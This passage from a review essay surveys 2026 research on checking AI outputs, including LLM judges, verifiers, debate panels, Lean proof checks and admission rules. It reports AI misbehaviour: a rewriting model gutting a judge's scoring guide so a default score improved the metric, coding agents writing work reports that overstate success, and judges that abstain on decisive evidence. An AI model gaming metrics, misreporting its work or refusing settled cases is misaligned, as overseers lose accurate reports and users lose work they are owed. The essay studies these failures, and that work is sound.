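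A model asked whether that agreement was complete would probably have noticed the missing text. A model is most useful as a second check when it makes different mistakes from the test, as with empty documents. *Bounded Loops* did not measure this because all the checks in its catalogue are fixed programs.

Tests written by models also have weaknesses. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studied generated tests for software repairs, keeping only tests that correctly failed on the unrepaired program. Rejecting a repair when such a test still failed was right 82% of the time, but accepting a repair when the test passed was right only 30% of the time, because a single test covers a small part of what the program does.

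A correct repair can fail a test because the test is wrong. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 30 tasks whose model-written tests had needed revision. Before revision, the tests rejected 68% of one model's correct repairs and 81% of another's, often because they checked for details of the reference solution that the task did not require. Revision cut those rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but it raised the share of wrong repairs that passed by 16 and 18 points. The rates do not describe model-written tests in general, because these were the tasks with poor tests and a model decided which repairs were correct. They do show that a model's opinion can be built into a test, which then rejects correct work even though the result comes from running code.

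### Reading a change and running it

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. An early prototype shows how an executed measurement can go wrong. Its judge rated code from 1 to 5 and was scored by its average distance from a set of reference ratings. The rewriting model replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with placeholder text, so the judge's replies contained no ratings, and a program silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 happened to be nearer the reference ratings than the judge's own 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken version.

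The later design first runs fixed checks on each proposed change, such as whether the instructions still produce the required output format. A model then reviews the change, and the system applies it and reruns the evaluation. The system rejects any change that fails a fixed check, even if the model approves it. If the score drops on the new run, the system reverses the change.

Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of tasks, these controls blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the fixed checks and received the model's approval, but made results worse when the system ran them, in one case cutting the pass rate from 89% to 33%. The reviewing model could not tell from the text of a change how it would behave, much as the OpenSSL reviewers could not tell from the code what the library would return. Wahi does not compare the system with a version that lacked the controls, so their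 overall effect is unknown.

The fixed checks made mistakes too. The instructions let the rewriting model add up to three new examples at a time, but the program rejected any change with more than one. Two of the 13 rejections seem to result from this mismatch. The designer set both limits and could have avoided these rejections by telling the model the real one.

Wahi runs its checks in order of how much compute they use, starting with fixed checks that use almost none. In the one run with full accounts, the models' exchange used about 15,000 tokens and the evaluation about 45 million. This order makes sense when nearly everything that passes the early checks goes on to the evaluation. In Mjolnir, the same order led a model to reject seven real findings on opinion alone, before a test could support them. An early review that rejects many items needs its own audit, which could simply test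 a random sample of the rejected items.

### Sending disagreements to the test

A model's opinion can be used as a veto, to decide which outputs to test, or to choose among outputs that the tests cannot distinguish.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. They rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. Requiring such a reviewer's approval would therefore block many correct designs, and asking the same model again does not help much. The paper advises combining different models or settling disagreements by simulating the design. A rejection would then lead to a simulation rather than being final.

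Older work on repairing software used the model to break ties. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a system chose among up to 26 attempts at each repair. Generated tests often gave several attempts the same score, while the model, which scored attempts without running them, could rely more on the agent's account of its work than on the repair. Used alone, each method levelled off at about 43% of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. The combined method kept only the attempts that the model ranked highest, ordered those by their test results, and broke ties with the model's score, which raised the result to 51%. Today's models solve far more of those problems, but the comparison still shows that combining two checks with different weaknesses can work better than using either alone.

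### Which part does the filtering?

When a system combines a model's judgement with fixed rules, people can easily give the rules too much credit. Moutesidis (2026) tested this in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, using an agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable practice applications and reports the weaknesses it finds. Before a finding goes into the report, a second model (the *verifier*) compares it with the captured evidence, and fixed rules then act on the verifier's decision. The rules can also lower a finding's severity or mark it false by themselves, but they raise a severity only if the verifier supplies an exact quotation.

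Moutesidis fixed the design, measures and statistical tests before the first run. The agent withdrew a median of two findings before reporting in the ten runs with this stage and a median of zero in the ten without it. The share of reported findings that were real was 47% with the stage and 35% without. But Moutesidis switched the verifier and the rules on and off together, so their separate effects are unknown.

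A second experiment separated them over 40 runs, 20 on each of two applications. Nearly every finding on one application was real in every setting, so the precision figures in the table come only from the other application. The remaining figures cover both.

| | Neither | Fixed rules only | Verifier only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reported findings that were real (median) | 40% | 31% | 44% | 50% |
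| Real findings that reached the report | 96% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| False findings caught | 2% | 0% | 18% | 23% |
| Findings removed by the verifier | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Findings removed by the fixed rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier did the filtering, and the rules never removed a finding on their own in any of the 40 runs. A simpler pattern check, which was on in every setting, wrongly marked five genuine findings as false, and the verifier restored three of them. Without a verifier, nothing could undo such mistakes.

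Moutesidis had also required the full design to keep at least 90% of the real findings, with 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few findings the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 87.5%, so it did not meet the requirement. The design lost one of the five missing findings, a real account takeover by the agent, because the program that hides passwords and other secrets had masked the words the verifier needed to quote.

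The rules still have uses despite these results. No verifier tried to raise a severity without a quotation, so the rule against doing so was never triggered. Like the checks on claims in Sauron, it guards against behaviour that a cooperative model seldom shows. The rules also keep a record of each decision. But the results suggest building a good verifier first. Even the full design let through more than three quarters of the false findings, which is a lot for a final filter.

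The figures for real and false findings rely on labels from a model in the same family as the agent and the verifier, so the three may share mistakes. People had not yet checked those labels when Moutesidis published, but the counts of removed findings do not depend on them. With five runs per setting on each application, the study was also too small to rule out that the rules and the verifier make each other more effective.

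### What a checked proof leaves open

As the careless translation of `average` showed, Lean can accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from what its author meant. Models that translate mathematics into Lean make the same kind of mistake, and Lean gives no warning.

Suppose the informal claim is that subtracting *m* from *n* and adding it back gives *n*. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. The formal version is therefore false unless it also assumes that *m* is at most *n*. A translation can also fail by assuming too much. Suppose a theorem assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

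These faults are common in machine translation into Lean. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation on 227 graduate-level statements in which Lean accepted 87% of a GPT-5.2 agent's translations as well-formed, but only 58% were faithful to the original.

ProofPatch helps reviewers find such faults by using Lean to test the statement. It can remove an assumption and check whether the original proof still works, search for a counterexample, or check whether the assumptions contradict each other. On the subtraction example, it drops the assumption and finds the counterexample *n* = 0, *m* = 1 in under half a second. If the proof still works without an assumption, the assumption was not needed, which may mean that the formal statement is narrower than the informal one.

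Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 statements whose sources had labelled them faithful or unfaithful. When only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions counted as faults, the checks flagged 47 statements, all but two of which were labelled unfaithful. The team then asked a model, Qwen3.5-122B, whether each statement was faithful, and tried two ways of combining its answers with the evidence from the checks.

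| How the verdict was reached | Accuracy on 1,487 statements |
| --- | --- |
| Model's opinion alone | 84.5% |
| Model's opinion with the evidence in its prompt | 84.0% |
| Model's opinion, with the evidence as a veto | 84.7% |

Putting the evidence in the prompt gave no improvement. The model already flagged most of the statements that the checks flagged, and Che and colleagues do not report how it used the evidence on the others. Using the evidence as a veto reversed the model's verdict on seven statements it had rated faithful, and five of these changes were improvements according to the labels. The other two statements were versions of one textbook exercise that are false when *n* is 0. They were labelled faithful in their source, but the reference version there excludes 0, so the veto was arguably right about those too.

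The pattern matches the inequalities for requiring both checks. The veto caught unfaithful statements that the model had passed, and it could not let through any that the model had rejected. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points because the evidence rarely added anything to the model's judgment. The comparison involved a single model, and the difference between the two uses of the evidence is small, but a veto at least ensures that a counterexample leads to rejection.

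The checks find only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others are true and consistent but don't match the informal version, for instance because "for every" and "there exists" are in the wrong order. Such a statement has no counterexample, and a proof of it will pass every check in Lean, so someone has to compare the formal version with the informal one.

A reviewer's approval of a theorem can go out of date. Suppose a reviewer approves a theorem about a function that keeps a number within a given range, and a colleague later changes how the function behaves when the range is empty. The theorem's text stays the same and its proof may still work, but it now describes a different function. ProofPatch records which definitions each approval relied on and asks for a new review if one of them changes. In a test on 229 real changes to Lean's main mathematics library, with invented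 approvals for every theorem in the affected files, it sent 118 of 12,898 approvals back for review. Comparing only the text of the theorems would have missed 78 of those.

A reviewer can also lock a statement so that no one can change it while working on the proof. Che and colleagues tested the locks by altering theorems, usually making them false, and asking the model to prove them. In most runs the model either returned the file unchanged or produced one that Lean rejected. In 13 runs it restored a missing assumption or left a gap in the proof, and the program rejected all 13. The lock stops a model from replacing a hard statement with an easier one, but it also stops the model from correcting a statement that is wrong.

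## When does genuine evidence fail to settle the dispute?

A Lean counterexample proves a statement false, whatever the reviewers think. Most evidence is less decisive, and can be genuine, correctly read and offered in good faith without giving a judge any reason to prefer one answer to another. Aly and colleagues tested an automated code judge that declared most comparisons a tie, and they name two conditions that evidence must meet. It must be *independent* of the answer under review, because a checker that only rereads the answer will agree with it. It must also *discriminate*, which means it must differ between the rival answers.

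Suppose the model that wrote `average` put the comment "works for empty lists" above it, and reviewer B quotes that comment. The quotation is genuine and supports B's claim, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the work in dispute. Running `average([2, 4, 6])` gives evidence that is independent of anyone's opinion, but both reviewers expected the result to be 4, so it doesn't help decide between them.

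Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why neither item helps:

odds that A is right after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A is right) / P(evidence | B is right).

The fraction is exactly 1 for the result 4, so the odds don't change. It is close to 1 for the comment, because a model that had overlooked the crash would have written the same words. For the crash of `average([])` the fraction is very large, because reviewer B's claim rules out a crash. Independence can be checked by tracing where the evidence came from, but checking whether evidence discriminates requires working out what it would have looked like if the rival answer were right.

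### Careful checks of the same questions

The code judge that Aly and colleagues tested runs on MARCH, a published framework designed to keep its checks independent. A *solver* reads a problem and one program and forms an opinion about whether the program is correct. A *proposer* turns that opinion into a list of small claims. A *checker* then answers each claim from the problem and the program, without seeing the solver's reasoning, so it cannot simply repeat that reasoning. MARCH does this for both programs, and the program that passes more of the claims about it wins.

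When the claims concern retrieved documents, evidence usually differs between rival answers without anyone having to arrange it, but with code it may not. If the proposer asks only whether each program reads the input and returns a number, a correct program and a subtly wrong one get the same result.

Aly and colleagues took two measurements from MARCH's logs, neither of which required knowing which program was correct. As mentioned earlier, 77% of comparisons had the same questions about both programs. The checker also agreed with 81% of the claims it received. A high rate of agreement could just mean that most claims were true, but a checker that nearly always agrees can seldom separate two programs.

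The first measurement is also used to decide when to withhold a comparison. Before the checker runs, a gate tests whether the proposer's questions can distinguish the programs, and withholds the comparison if they can't. The gate needs no extra model calls. The table shows the share of correct choices at each level of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Same model, asked directly | MARCH on every comparison | Share the gate let through | MARCH on that share |
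| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

These figures imply that MARCH had been right on only about 4% of the comparisons the gate withheld, so declining them lost very few correct answers. The gate withheld about half of the comparisons, fewer than the 77% with the same questions, and Aly and colleagues do not explain the difference. Repeated questions were only part of the problem. On easy problems, a model that picked the right program 94% of the time when asked directly did so only 43.5% of the time inside MARCH, even after the gate. The model could often tell which program was wrong but did not express this in its small claims. The judges were small Qwen models, and nobody has reported whether a leading model would write claims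 that better distinguish the programs.

Test suites can have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvector (a direction the matrix only stretches) and its eigenvalue (the amount of stretching) faster than a standard library. One agent used a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that fails when the entries differ greatly in size. The program still passed the benchmark's official tests. Both correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so they used the same single matrix for each size, and the speed test didn't check the answers. The passes were genuine, but they didn't distinguish the faulty program from a correct one.

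Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. It also confirmed that the standard library's answer met the condition on the same matrix. Without that second run, the failure might have meant only that no program could meet the condition on that matrix.

Some competing answers are too close for a test to tell apart. On one research-level mathematics problem, an agent started with the same wrong number whether it worked alone or with the verifier. The number differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted it by analysis instead, and the agent working with the verifier then corrected its answer.

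### More discussion of the same passages

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested whether several reviewers can together find what one misses, using a task where the judge must decide whether a claim follows from the passages supplied. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat took different roles. The *skeptic* looked for contradictions and gaps, the *advocate* accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the *domain expert* checked names, quantities and each part of the claim. They judged separately, read each other's arguments, and judged again.

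A fixed rule then combined the votes, and two matching votes decided the verdict. The skeptic also had a veto, but the majority check came first, so the veto could matter only when no two votes matched.

Ji compared this panel with a single call to GPT-5 mini on 1,950 examples from six datasets. The panel scored 8.5 percentage points higher on Wikipedia claims with subtle edits and 4.4 points lower on scientific claims. On three datasets the difference was too small to be sure of. On the sixth, the panel reliably scored higher, at 50.5% compared with 48.5%, but the examples were split evenly between two labels, so guessing would have done about as well.

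The single judge was a different and probably weaker model, so these differences don't isolate the effect of debate. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on the Wikipedia claims, the panel went from leading to trailing by 1.3 points.

The results within the panel are better evidence, because the model stayed the same there. Second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round, with a median score of 0.07 on a measure of new content where 0 means none. Accuracy on the scientific claims varied between 73% and 81% depending on who spoke first, although the passages were identical.

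Ji's explanation is that discussion mainly moves the threshold for calling a claim supported. On the Wikipedia claims, the panel recognised 76% of the supported ones, compared with 58% for the single judge, and did about equally well on the unsupported ones. Where the single judge was already well balanced, the same shift would do harm.

Ji then had a model rewrite the three role prompts. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53% to 59%. The panel had previously abstained on all seven newly correct verdicts, so this too was a change of threshold. On 49 of the 120 examples, the panel was wrong under every prompt Ji tried. The advocate and the domain expert usually erred together (their errors had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means always). Because two votes decide the verdict, they could outvote the skeptic even when the skeptic was right.

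If the shared passages are the limit, fetching new ones during the debate should help. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that does this. Two opposing counsels argue over a claim about COVID-19. In each round, both name a gap in the evidence and search medical abstracts to fill it, and a program rejects results too similar to what they already have. Three judges, each a different model, then vote.

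Without searches during debate, the evidence pool shrank from about 68 items to 38. Accuracy on 120 claims fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while agreement between the judges rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chowdhury and colleagues call this an epistemic bubble, in which the judges confidently agree on wrong conclusions.

The result fits Ji's account, but it is weak evidence on its own. The version without searches also limited debates to three rounds instead of ten and had no rule for stopping early. The drop in accuracy was nine claims, and three runs of the full system scored 95%, 82% and 79%, which is a wider spread than the drop. Switching off the counsels' self-criticism raised agreement almost as much (to 0.59) and lowered accuracy by less than one point. So higher agreement didn't reliably mean lower accuracy either, and an adjudicator should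 probably treat agreement as little evidence that a verdict is right or wrong.

More evidence did not always improve accuracy. A single call to GPT-5-mini, with about 19 retrieved items and no debate, was right on 85.8% of the claims. The full courtroom scored lower with more than three times as much evidence.

### When the evidence comes from the party under review

People who hand a task to a coding agent often read only its closing report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established.

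In one session, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The agent had made the edit, but the new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. A reviewer could have quoted the agent's report accurately, and the edit it described was real, but the quotation would have shown only that the agent believed the fix worked.

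Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because if it misunderstands its own code, it will describe the code wrongly.

The records of a session are better evidence than the agent's report because they include the output of the tools the agent ran. A detector that compared each claim with those records scored 93% at separating faithful reports from unfaithful ones. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. But the records cover only what the agent chose to run, so if it never restarted the server, they contain no evidence of what a restart would do.

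Sun and colleagues build this distinction into Agent-as-a-Verifier. Each requirement has a minimum source of evidence. *Record* evidence is what the agent's logged tool calls showed, and *world* evidence comes from a fresh check of the files it delivered. A record can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement that needs world evidence. For the same reason, a final verdict that rests only on records becomes "unverified".

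This rule can still let through circular evidence. One task was to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. The agent got the ranking wrong. Agent-as-a-Verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, checked the delivered document against the ranking in the agent's own log, found a match, and marked the wrong answer as verified. When Sun and colleagues switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it confirmed only what the log reported and what the file contained, and the verdict fell to "partial".

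In another task, the agent had repaired a database. The verifier inspected the delivered files, as the rule requires, but compared them against the agent's own repaired copy, and both models accepted the result. Inspecting the files directly does not make a check independent if the reference also comes from the agent. Mistakes of this kind account for two of the six tasks on which the system chose badly.

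The verifier still helped agents that received its objections as they worked. The same agent solved 73 of 87 programming and system tasks with the verifier, compared with 63 without it, and 45 of 50 security tasks, compared with 37. Each run with the verifier took about ten times as long.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) suggests publishing three grades with every audit of an AI agent, for the independence of the auditor, the auditor's model and the evidence. It calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". In its mathematical model, an audit that uses the agent's own model family and the provider's logs can, in the worst case, uncover nothing.

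de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, apply a similar idea to paying agents for their work. Every item of evidence, from a test log to an agent's own account, has a tag for how far it counts, and no significant payment may rest on evidence below a minimum that the parties agreed in advance. The design is a specification without experiments. It also leaves the agent to assemble most of the evidence, although outside parties can add theirs directly. The tags grade what is in the file, so they offer no protection against an honest agent that never thought to run the decisive check.

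### Does a reviewer from another company help?

Independent evidence is of limited use if the reviewers who read it all make the same mistake, so many designers use models from different companies. To see how much this buys, take *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. The average of their votes varies as much as the average of this many independent judges:

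effective number of judges = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation no panel is equivalent to more than about five independent judges.

Two studies measured ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

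| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

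Using judges from different companies gave little protection against shared errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Across all the leading models, pairs from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

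Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were each right about two thirds of the time. If they had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, but the actual figure was 91%. The whole panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%, and the best member beat the panel on two other sets of questions.

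Some questions are hard for every judge, which explains some of the correlation but at most about a third of the shortfall in Kohli's data. Another part of the shortfall may come from the answer key, which is a majority vote of 100 people, because Kohli deliberately included ambiguous sentences. When all nine models disagree with a narrow majority of people, it isn't obvious who is mistaken.

A larger effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. By majority vote, the three leading models were right on 93.3% of the pairs, while the mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5%. The weaker models made errors that were more independent but also more frequent.

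In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The study counts four of those six as genuine shared errors. In one physics question, all four models mishandled a period of acceleration in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A fifth model would probably have given the same wrong answer.

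In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check research reports and coding sessions against written criteria. On a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect judgment 100, the best scores were 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the coding. Majority voting made the verdicts more reliable, but each extra vote helped less than the one before.

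The judges in all these studies voted. Reviewers who look for faults can instead pool their findings, so a fault counts even if only one of them finds it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways of reviewing 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, after Claude planted five errors in each. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). Over other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and the Claude pairs 30% to 43%.

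GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference too small to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, scored below Claude reviewing its own work. Claude also did best on code, while the outside models did better on the tutorials. The outside models also raised some false alarms, mostly by flagging a tool or feature mentioned in the text as nonexistent.

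A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing the findings with descriptions in Korean. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English and most of the others were in Korean, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found and made the second model look more useful than it was.

A second company's model seems more useful for finding errors than for judging them. If only one reviewer notices a flaw, it can add the flaw to the pool for a test to confirm, but in a vote it would lose. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave the Tribunal an auditor from another model family, its certificates became neither more accurate nor more independent of the judge. The benefit in Song's experiment was also limited, because the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 150 errors, and no admission rule can recover a finding that neither model proposed.

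## What do strict rules of admission cost?

Admission rules also discard findings that models propose, including some correct ones. The Tribunal abstained on 44% of its claims, and requiring both a test and a model to approve an output rejects more sound work than requiring the test alone. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and what happens to the undecided cases.

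### When a verdict is worth the risk

Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and referring the case to someone else costs r points. If the verdict has a chance p of being right, it is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, and a referral is worth −r. Deciding is better when p − L(1 − p) > −r, which rearranges to

p > (L − r) / (1 + L).

With L = 4 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, so a judge who is 65% sure that `average` is safe should refer it. If a wrong verdict loses only 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The judge should then never abstain on a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

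Pavlíček and colleagues point out that a fixed referral cost is a simplification, because whoever receives the case can also be wrong. If that person is right with probability q and the time lost by referring is valued at c, deciding is better than referring when p > q − c / (1 + L). With q = 0.9, c = 0.5 and L = 4, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

The formula needs a probability for each case, and a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. An admission rule instead uses a cruder signal, whether the evidence was admitted. This works if the probability is above the threshold for admitted cases and below it for excluded ones. The Tribunal's certificates were right 78% of the time, and the judge was right on 48% of the claims where the Tribunal abstained. Abstaining on those claims is therefore worthwhile at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.25 it discards verdicts worth giving, because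 48% is above the threshold.

The published counts for the 300 claims show how much the ranking of procedures depends on L. The scores below treat every abstention, failure and answer of "not enough information" as a referral, with a penalty of 0.5.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Referred | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B judge, asked once | 153 | 50 | 97 | 54.5 | −95.5 |
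| 9B judge, vote of five | 163 | 49 | 88 | 70 | −77 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B in every role | 130 | 36 | 134 | 27 | −81 |
| 27B judge, asked once | 118 | 28 | 154 | 13 | −71 |

The reluctant 27B judge ranks last when the penalty for errors is low and first when it is high. Its lead in the last column is tiny, since turning one right verdict into a wrong one lowers the score by 5 points, so it is fairer to say that its reluctance stops being a handicap. Even at the higher penalty, every procedure scores better than referring all 300 claims, which would score −150.

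### Four rules and the Labor Day claim

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, by the team behind the Tribunal, measured what rules of this kind throw away. A 9B model judged 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two collections of claims about Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. In the first part of the study, the system searched only passages selected from the human annotators' evidence, so the judge nearly always had what it needed. A program then checked each reply against four rules and changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke one:

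- Under *stance alignment*, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- Under *coverage*, a verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Under *conflict declaration*, passages pointing both ways require the verdict "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
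- Under *attribution review*, a word such as "said" or "announced" in the claim triggers a second model call, which checks that the passages establish who said what and when.

One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

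The rule did not improve accuracy here, because it replaced one wrong answer with another. It did help under the formula, which gives a referral a penalty of 0.5 and an error a penalty of 4. But it still wasted information. If the program had computed the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages, it would have been right on this claim and on the four others with the same contradiction.

34 claims that the annotators had labelled "supported" or "refuted" ended as "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these itself, and the rules overturned its decision on the other 18. When it abstained, it often required a more explicit statement than the annotators had. For example, when the evidence described a film as science fiction, it did not conclude that the film was not horror.

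Most of the loss was on AVeriTeC, where the rules cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Both totals come from the same replies, before and after the rules were applied, so variation between runs cannot explain the drop. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66.

The rules were not equally to blame. The table covers all three collections.

| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Of these, right | Of these, wrong |
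| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.7, a rule should overturn a group of verdicts if fewer than 70% of them are right. Stance alignment and conflict declaration easily meet that condition. For attribution review the figure is exactly 70%, so the rule has no net effect when the penalty for an error is 4 points and does harm when the penalty is smaller. The counts are small, but they suggest repairing one rule instead of abandoning all four.

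The repair would start with the list of words that trigger the review. The program misclassified "states" as a verb of speech in the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria. Another claim said that the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county "had been declared" by a certain date, and the review blocked a refutation based on a passage reporting no confirmed cases on that date.

The effect of a rule on accuracy also depends on the judge. The team gave ten models identical packets and applied the first three rules. Of the 114 verdicts that the rules overturned, 57 had been right. Across the models, the net effect ranged from a gain of four right verdicts to a loss of 15. The model that lost 15 often wrote "supported" while reporting too little coverage, so the coverage rule overturned those verdicts. A designer who changes the judge therefore needs to measure the effect of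 the rules again.

### Moving the bar in a paper-checking system

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested several levels of strictness on the same claims. Its system extracts the claims in a research paper and checks them against related literature and the paper's derivations, experimental design and code. A model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours. A program then labels the claim supported, flawed, questioned (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or unverified.

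Before the program can label a claim "supported", some of the checks that apply to it must find sufficient support. A setting called the gate determines how many. The lenient gate requires one, the moderate gate two thirds and the strict gate all. For a claim with four applicable checks, that means one, three and four respectively. All three gates also block claims with unresolved contradictions.

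The test covered 300 papers, in which annotators had labelled 4,033 claims as supported and 3,050 as flawed or questioned. The comparison system was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which used the same model, budget and verification instructions.

| System | Flawed or questioned claims passed as supported | Supported claims passed as supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview, lenient gate | 10.4% | 84.7% |
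| FactReview, moderate gate | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| FactReview, moderate gate, with a model applying the final rules | 12.4% | 80.9% |

Yue and colleagues call the first measure "false support" and the second "coverage". Coverage here does not mean the share of cases that get a verdict. The strict gate lowered both figures further.

Moving from the lenient to the moderate gate stopped about 110 false accepts and held back about 290 sound claims. The stricter gate is worth using if accepting an unsound claim does at least 2.6 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. For a reviewer, a sound claim marked "unverified" only means more reading, so the tradeoff seems reasonable. It might not seem reasonable to an author whose paper is rejected automatically for the same reason.

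Strictness alone does not explain the advantage over Codex, because the lenient gate also beat Codex on both measures. The last row of the table suggests that part of the advantage comes from having a program apply the decision rules. False support nearly doubled when the model applied them instead, even though it received the complete rules and the claims, evidence and judgements of sufficiency were the same as in the row above. This is unusually clean evidence that enforcing a restriction works better than instructing a model to follow it.

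FactReview's own software proposed the candidate claims, and the annotators corrected the list and added claims it had missed. Starting from that list may favour FactReview somewhat. The annotators also disagreed with each other on about 17% of a sample of 500 claims, so no system could be expected to match their labels perfectly.

### A judge can be too cautious without any rules

The fact-checking judge abstained on 15 claims by itself, which shows that caution can come from the model. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more caution in their system DebateCV. Two models argue for and against an AVeriTeC claim from the same evidence for up to three rounds, and a *moderator* gives the verdict.

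Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, judged 500 claims using evidence retrieved from the web. It was right on 53.8% as an untrained debate moderator and on 62.4% when it read the evidence and answered without a debate. As moderator, it often gave a neutral verdict when the evidence was decisive. It answered "not enough evidence" for 25.0% of the claims that should have had a different verdict. The equivalent rate for "conflicting evidence" was 6.3%. He et al. suggest that the model avoids contradicting either debater.

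The untrained moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, but on 31% of those that went to three. Harder claims probably need more rounds, so debate length may not have caused all of the drop in accuracy.

To train the moderator, the team needed debates paired with right verdicts, and made them in three steps:

1. The untrained system debated 3,068 claims for which fact-checkers had already given verdicts.
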